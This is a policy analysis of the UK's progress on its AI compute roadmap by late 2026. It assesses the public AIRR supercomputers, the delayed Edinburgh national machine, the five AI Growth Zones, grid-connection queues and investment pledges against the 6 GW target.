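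The £750 million machine would have to supply nearly all of the 420 exaFLOPS targeted for 2030. The power looks manageable. Isambard-AI delivers about 4 exaFLOPS per megawatt, and the new machine would need about 13 if it used the full 30 MW. Money is the tighter constraint. The first phase of the AIRR cost about £12 million per exaFLOPS, and the new machine would have to cost about £1.9 million, less than a sixth of that. DSIT's figures imply a roughly fourfold gain in speed per chip over five years, which wouldn't be enough if prices per chip stayed the same. Quoting the machine's speed at 4-bit precision would probably bring 420 within reach. Whether the government meets its target may therefore depend on the precision it uses, which it should publish before it picks the chips.

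### Getting time on the machines

DSIT also promised "AIRRPORT", a single service through which users would submit jobs, move work between machines and manage their data. It would be most useful once the AIRR included rented cloud capacity, since users would otherwise have to learn a different system for each supplier. DSIT's July 2026 account of the programme does not mention AIRRPORT, and there is little reason to count it as delivered until researchers can log in to it.

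The AIRR is free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and smaller firms, Baroness Lloyd, a government spokesperson in the Lords, confirmed in a February 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that Isambard-AI had around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, which its director said was above expectations.

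DSIT planned to divide time on the public supercomputers between a general track for short projects, a mission-driven track for priorities such as fusion and medical research, and time reserved for the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, which decide for themselves how to use it. The roadmap sets no percentage for any track, so it provides no standard for judging whether general users get a fair share.

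Delivery matters more now than it did in 2025 because in June 2026 the UK government said it was doubling the AIRR time available to firms backed by the Sovereign AI fund. The policy has a decent rationale, since start-ups that need thousands of chips to train a model can't easily get them elsewhere. But the AIRR had barely grown by then, and unless Zenith adds enough capacity, every extra hour for those firms comes out of someone else's allocation.

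### What the first evaluation found

DSIT hired the consultancy London Economics to find out whether the AIRR's £250 million first phase had met its aims, which included better access to computing, more scientific output and safer AI. The contract was worth £265,224, according to BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*. BIST published the resulting *Baseline evaluation of the AI Research Resource* in November 2026.

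London Economics reviewed the programme's set-up and early operation and surveyed users. Salmon reports that the firm called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects. The vast majority of users surveyed said the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths of users said the AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services.

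The finding on speed is the most useful because it suggests that the state can build supercomputers quickly when it has a site and a supplier. I put much less weight on the two-fifths figure.

This evidence is self-reported by users who had received something valuable for free, and Salmon doesn't say how many of them responded. To learn how much the AIRR contributed, London Economics would need to compare them with similar applicants who were turned away. A baseline study mostly records a starting point, and later rounds should provide more evidence.

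The AIRR met demand at first. London Economics linked the later strain to new allocations, particularly those for Sovereign AI firms. The machines are also ageing. Salmon notes that in the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the Top500 and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

A companion report on the benefits of public AI computing gives a central estimate of £6 returned for every £1 spent. It covers the government's AI compute investments in general, so it is weak evidence on whether the AIRR in particular is worth expanding. Isambard-AI had been in full service for little more than a year, and research usually takes much longer than that to produce benefits, so most of the £6 must be a projection. The result will also depend heavily on what would have happened without the public machines, since some users would have rented commercial chips or worked abroad. If a third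 of the benefits would have arisen anyway, the £6 falls to £4. A high return on the first £250 million also doesn't guarantee the same on the next £1 billion, because the best projects tend to get computing time first.

### Edinburgh is late, and its old machine has gone

In its autumn newsletter, EPCC (2026) now expects the new national supercomputer to enter service in the first quarter of 2028. Bidding opened at the end of July 2026, and EPCC expects to announce a winner in early 2027. The expected start is about a year later than DSIT's "early 2027" date, but perhaps only a few weeks later than its looser "2027".

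Construction is going better. EPCC is expanding a 6 MW computer room to 30 MW, with 24 MW for the supercomputer, and says the work is on schedule. Builders completed the frame in September, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). DSIT promised a machine that would have ranked in the world's top five in 2025, but nobody can check this yet because the machine's size depends on the winning bid. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, expects a large system built around GPUs, the type of chip also used for most AI. He called it "disappointing" that Britain hadn't moved faster, but said the wait had given researchers time to adapt many common programs to GPUs.

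EPCC was apparently still the only National Supercomputing Centre in autumn 2026. DSIT had promised to designate more, without saying how many or when. DSIT's hardware plan lists Bristol and Cambridge among the national supercomputing facilities but doesn't give them the title. The title seems to have brought EPCC some influence, since Parsons now chairs the group buying the Edinburgh machine and EPCC had never taken part in such a purchase before.

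The worst failure so far is UKRI's closure of ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, in November 2026. This leaves a gap of 14 to 16 months even if the new machine arrives on its revised date. Parsons called the decision inexplicable. He runs the centre that hosted ARCHER2, so he has an interest in keeping it open, but DSIT had promised stable funding in the roadmap to prevent such "cliff-edges".

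Other machines can take on some of the work. Zenith runs simulations as well as AI, and the UK government describes Edinburgh, the AIRR and the other national machines as complementary. Scientists who use niche programs that their communities are still adapting to GPUs will probably find it hardest to move, and 17 months into the roadmap they have less computing power than when it began.

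## Judging delivery of 6 gigawatts and the AI Growth Zones

Ministers have much less control over the 6 GW than over the public supercomputers, because private developers build only where they can get land, power and a paying customer. By December 2026 none of the five AI Growth Zones was close to its 500 MW minimum. In April Computer Weekly put the total installed capacity of Scotland and of the north-east of England, which have one zone each, at around 50 MW apiece.

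### How a zone becomes working capacity

Councils, regional authorities and companies can apply for zone status at any time, according to the UK government's guidance, *AI Growth Zones*. Construction Enquirer's *Government opens bidding for new AI Growth Zones* lists the original criteria, which required an existing power connection of at least 500 MW or "a clear vision" of how to increase the supply. A site can therefore become a zone before it has that much power.

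The developer then needs planning permission. Councils in England must give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and developers can opt to have a minister decide instead. The government's draft planning statement would send sites with an IT load of 100 MW or more to a minister, according to EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026). DSIT had promised to consult on the statement by February 2026, the law firm CMS notes. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published it eight months late and will take comments until 8 January 2027. The statement applies only to England, so it won't help the three zones in Wales and Scotland. English councils also have a financial reason to approve data centres, because they can keep all the growth in business rates from a zone for 25 years, as Baroness Lloyd told the Lords.

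Power is usually the slowest step. Projects wait up to eight years for a grid connection, according to WiredGov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026). *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem, puts data centres' requests at about 73 GW, well above Great Britain's peak demand. DSIT proposed to clear speculative projects out of the queue and reserve capacity for the zones, which could save years where the wires already exist. Other sites need new infrastructure. National Grid expects to open a substation for Teesside's data centres by the end of 2029, as Woollacott reported in *National Grid plans massive new substation to support Teesside data center plans* (2026).

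Clark and colleagues write that the government will let "exceptionally strategic" sites generate their own power with gas turbines while they wait for a grid connection. That may be the quickest way to get a large site running before 2030, but it would increase emissions.

Finance and customers depend on each other and on when a site will get power. Lenders want the site to have a tenant, and tenants want to know when the power will arrive. In Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*, Andrew Lloyd of the property data firm Search Acumen suggests that developers may not pay planning fees until they have a confirmed power connection. The government can help by guaranteeing loans, cutting a site's electricity bill or becoming a customer itself.

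Computer Weekly assumes construction takes about three years, so a site would have to start building in 2027 to open in 2030. The tenant then has to fill it with chips, which usually cost more than the building. Ofgem's figures imply an average capital cost of £9.5 million per megawatt, while the AIRR's first phase, chips included, cost more than £25 million per megawatt. Ministers have very little influence over whether tenants buy the chips, and a finished data centre could stand half empty if AI companies cut their budgets.

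### The five zones in December 2026

| Zone | Named | Promised power | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | January 2025 | 100 MW at first, then 500 MW; no date | 1.4 MW fusion supercomputer; investors invited for the rest |
| North East (Blyth and Cobalt Park) | September 2025 | 1.1 GW over six years | Consent for ten data centres; OpenAI's project paused |
| North Wales (Anglesey and Gwynedd) | November 2025 | Programme minimum of 500 MW | No investor when named |
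| South Wales | November 2025 | Programme minimum of 500 MW | First tenant signed, at Newport |
| Lanarkshire | January 2026 | Up to 500 MW | £300 million of finance; one data centre expanding, a second to follow |

The roadmap's first milestone was for ministers to confirm the first zones and for development to begin, both by the end of 2025. Ministers confirmed the first zones in time, and *AI Growth Zones* (Narayan, 2026) listed four on 8 January. It is doubtful that development began by the deadline. Computer Weekly reported that North Wales had no investment partner when ministers announced the zone, and that construction would wait for a deal. *60 years of fusion at Culham*, from the UKAEA, the public body that owns the Culham site, invites investors to come forward.

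The North East had made more progress, but mostly before it became a zone. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) points out that ten large data centres there received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the zone was announced. The newsletter draws on *Zoned Out*, a critical report by Spotlight on Corruption on which the newsletter's author advised, but the dates are easy to check.

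Planning data support the same conclusion. Data Centre Review reports that South Oxfordshire, where Culham is, granted one relevant permission in 2025, after five in 2024 and eight in 2023. North Tyneside, which includes Cobalt Park, granted ten, up from four, but many of those projects were under way before the zone existed. Designation hasn't yet sped up planning much, but a year or so is too short to call the policy a failure.

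The 500 MW test is harder, and Culham meets it only at peak. A UKAEA tender notice describes power supplies there that can deliver 575 MW at peak but only 144 MW continuously. The site's old fusion experiment needed huge bursts of electricity, whereas a data centre runs all day, so Culham falls far short unless National Grid strengthens the supply. The only computer with a start date was Sunrise, which UKAEA's *£45 million for UK’s first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy* describes as a first step for the zone. Sunrise's 1.4 MW is about 0.3% of the 500 MW.

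Lanarkshire has probably made the most solid progress. Its developer, DataVita, secured £300 million to expand one data centre and build a second, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). DataVita's managing director, Danny Quinn, said that work was well advanced and that customers had contracted every megawatt.

At Ofgem's average cost, however, £300 million would pay for only about 32 MW. The whole scheme is priced at £8.2 billion. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reported that a Guardian investigation in July alleged that the scheme's plans for getting power to the site had been misrepresented. Quinn and the Guardian could both be right, since Quinn seems to have been talking about the small first phase. Ministers also told Parliament that Lanarkshire would provide "up to"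 500 MW, whereas the roadmap set 500 MW as the minimum.

Only the North East has a published figure above 1 GW, and it comes from a weak source, Wikipedia's *Draft:AI Growth Zones*. A six-year schedule starting in September 2025 would end in 2031, so no zone would pass the 1 GW test by 2030.

### Counting towards 6 GW

Published estimates of UK capacity differ because they count different things. Computer Weekly took planning applications from the construction tracker Barbour ABI, found existing sites through their energy certificates, and estimated much of the capacity from floor area. It warns that this method probably undercounts. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's electricity system, forecasts how much capacity will have a grid connection. Oxford Economics adds up announced capacity, and Ofgem counts requests for grid connections.

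| Source | Now | Later | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Weekly | 1.6 GW | 4.9 GW by 2030 | Existing sites plus projects with planning consent |
| NESO | 2.0 GW | 5.2 GW in 2030 | Forecast of connected capacity |
| Oxford Economics | 2.9 GW | 9.1 GW, no fixed date | Existing sites plus everything announced |
| Ofgem | Not counted | 73 GW, no fixed date | Requests for grid connections |

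Ofgem's number is the least useful for predicting 2030. It covers around 315 projects, and Ofgem wants to reform the queue because joining it costs so little. An earlier Ofgem count had about 140 projects seeking 50 GW. Of these, 71 had made a financial commitment, and they accounted for about 20 GW, which is still ten times what Britain has now.

NESO's forecast is probably the best guide, because it allows for projects that never happen. Its range for 2030 was 3.7 to 6.3 GW, so 6 GW is possible but near the top. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) compares Ofgem's queue with a newer NESO outlook, in which capacity rises from 2 GW in 2025 to 8.7 GW in 2036. On that path, capacity would reach about 5 GW in 2030 if it grew by the same amount each year, or about 3.9 GW if it grew by the same percentage.

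Computer Weekly also gives 6.2 GW for 2030 if projects without planning consent go ahead. It describes this as the total for unapproved projects alone, but its conclusion that there is "just about enough" for 6 GW makes sense only if the 6.2 GW includes everything.

Whether those sites meet the target depends on how capacity is counted. If the 6.2 GW is the power drawn by whole sites, including cooling, dividing it by 1.3 gives a rough IT load, because HM Treasury expects new data centres to draw no more than 1.3 watts in total for each watt that reaches the computers. Most old data centres can't hold AI chips, so counting only the new ones gives a rough figure for AI-capable capacity.

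| Which capacity counts | GW | At least 6 GW? |
|---|---|---|
| All sites planned for 2030, by grid power | 6.2 | Yes |
| The same sites, by IT load | 4.8 | No |
| New sites only, by IT load | 3.5 | No |
| New sites with planning consent, by IT load | 2.5 | No |
| AI capacity already operating in 2025, on DSIT's figures | 0.5 | No |

DSIT's forecast was in IT load, so the first row is the wrong comparison. The 3.5 GW figure is the closest match for what the roadmap describes, but it assumes that every unapproved project gets consent and opens on time.

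### The warnings, and what the government has done

The Tony Blair Institute warned within weeks of the roadmap that Britain was building too slowly, and events since then have mostly supported it. The trade body techUK, in *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026), calls the queue for grid connections "arguably the most significant barrier" to data centres. In September, Euronews reported in *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) that the UK's largest planned AI supercomputer may not get enough power until the 2030s. Its developer is the British company Nscale (Cawley, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*, 2026).

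Nscale's site needs 50 MW at first and perhaps 90 MW later. Delaying the first 50 MW removes less than 1% of the 6 GW. The delay is still worrying because 50 MW is only a tenth of the power each growth zone needs. But grid problems are local, and a zone on an old industrial site with high-capacity cables may connect sooner than a smaller project elsewhere.

Nscale was also OpenAI's partner in Stargate UK, a project partly at Cobalt Park. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* that it would "explore" using up to 8,000 AI chips there in early 2026, and possibly 31,000 over time. It paused the project on 9 April, blaming regulation and energy costs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Bloomberg adds that OpenAI was reining in its spending before a stock market listing, so British electricity may be only part of the reason. If each chip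 needs a kilowatt, as DSIT assumed, even 31,000 chips would have used about 31 MW.

Ofgem's main answer to the queue is a deposit. The developer of a data centre above 40 MW would have to put up between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when accepting a connection offer, and would get the money back only if the project went ahead. For a 500 MW site, the deposit would be between £119 million and £356 million, which should deter most people who are holding a place in the hope of selling it. Developers would also have to show at set stages that they had a credible customer, finance and orders for electrical equipment, or risk losing their place.

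This is a sensible reform, but it came late. Ofgem consulted on it a year after the roadmap and planned to decide in late 2026, which leaves about three years for it to affect anything that opens by 2030. Substations would still need to be built even if the queue were shorter. The deposit will also be harder for small British developers to raise than for American technology giants.

The help with electricity bills looks too small. Anthony at GridteamAI reports that very large business users in the UK paid 21.76p per kilowatt hour in late 2025, compared with a median of 10.47p across 14 European countries. A data centre drawing 100 MW all year would pay about £99 million more than at the median price. From April 2027, subject to legislation, AI Growth Zones will get discounts of up to 2.4p per kilowatt hour in Scotland and up to 1.4p in the North East. The full Scottish discount would cut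 the price to about 19.4p, still 85% above the median.

### Pledges and spending

Ministers often answer doubts about the zones with investment totals, but few of these totals represent money already spent. The UK government describes its £100 billion figure as an estimate of how far its reforms would speed up projects. The North East zone's "up to £20 billion" was also an estimate. EuropeanPowell reports that Spotlight on Corruption learned, through a freedom of information request, that DSIT had calculated how much investment it would take to use the site's electricity supply. That amount was then announced as investment the zone could attract.

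Company pledges are better evidence, since a named firm has at least put its reputation behind them. In September 2025, American technology firms promised a combined £31 billion, most of it from Microsoft. But Anthony at GridteamAI found no company document that splits capital spending by country, so outsiders can't see how much of the money has arrived. In November 2026, the energy company Drax announced a £20 billion data-centre plan for its Yorkshire power station, as Stan reported in *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station* (2026). This is also only a plan, and the site is outside the five zones.

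Lanarkshire's £300 million is stronger evidence of delivery, because banks have agreed to lend it for specific buildings. It is about 1% of the £28 billion that ministers expect the zones to attract. The loan also needed a £202 million guarantee from the state-owned National Wealth Fund, so taxpayers carry a large part of the risk. In South Wales, the cloud company Nebius agreed to install AI equipment at Vantage's Newport campus, which is also real progress. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* similarly describes the programme's figures as mainly commitments and forecasts rather than working capacity.

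### Whether a British address gives British control

DSIT treats computing as serving national aims if it is in the UK and aligned with the government's goals, even if it is not British-owned. In October 2026, HM Treasury supported this approach by arguing that the NHS and defence can't rely entirely on overseas infrastructure and that domestic data centres give Britain more options if computing runs short worldwide.

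A data centre in Lanarkshire is subject to British courts and regulators, and nobody can cut it off by severing an undersea cable. But the owner still decides whom to serve, what to charge and whether to build at all. OpenAI promoted Stargate UK as part of a programme to help governments develop "sovereign AI capabilities", then paused it when the conditions didn't suit the company. Alexander found that American technology giants are taking over the British sector, so this problem gets bigger as capacity grows.

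British ownership alone wouldn't give Britain control over its computing power. Nscale is British, but it still depends on Nvidia's chips and the grid. Foreign companies also have far more money to invest, so a rule against them would probably leave Britain with less computing power and not much more control over it.

The Treasury's claim that protecting the national interest "will require 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030" is harder to defend. DSIT's similar figure covered total demand, including work that could run abroad, so it is a poor guide to how much computing Britain needs for its security.

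Contracts would give the UK more control over computing capacity than having the data centres on its soil does. The government could reserve part of a site for public services, with a right to use it in a crisis, whoever owned the building. It planned something similar at Culham, where a private partner was to provide "dedicated public sector computing capacity" alongside its commercial business, according to Computer Weekly.
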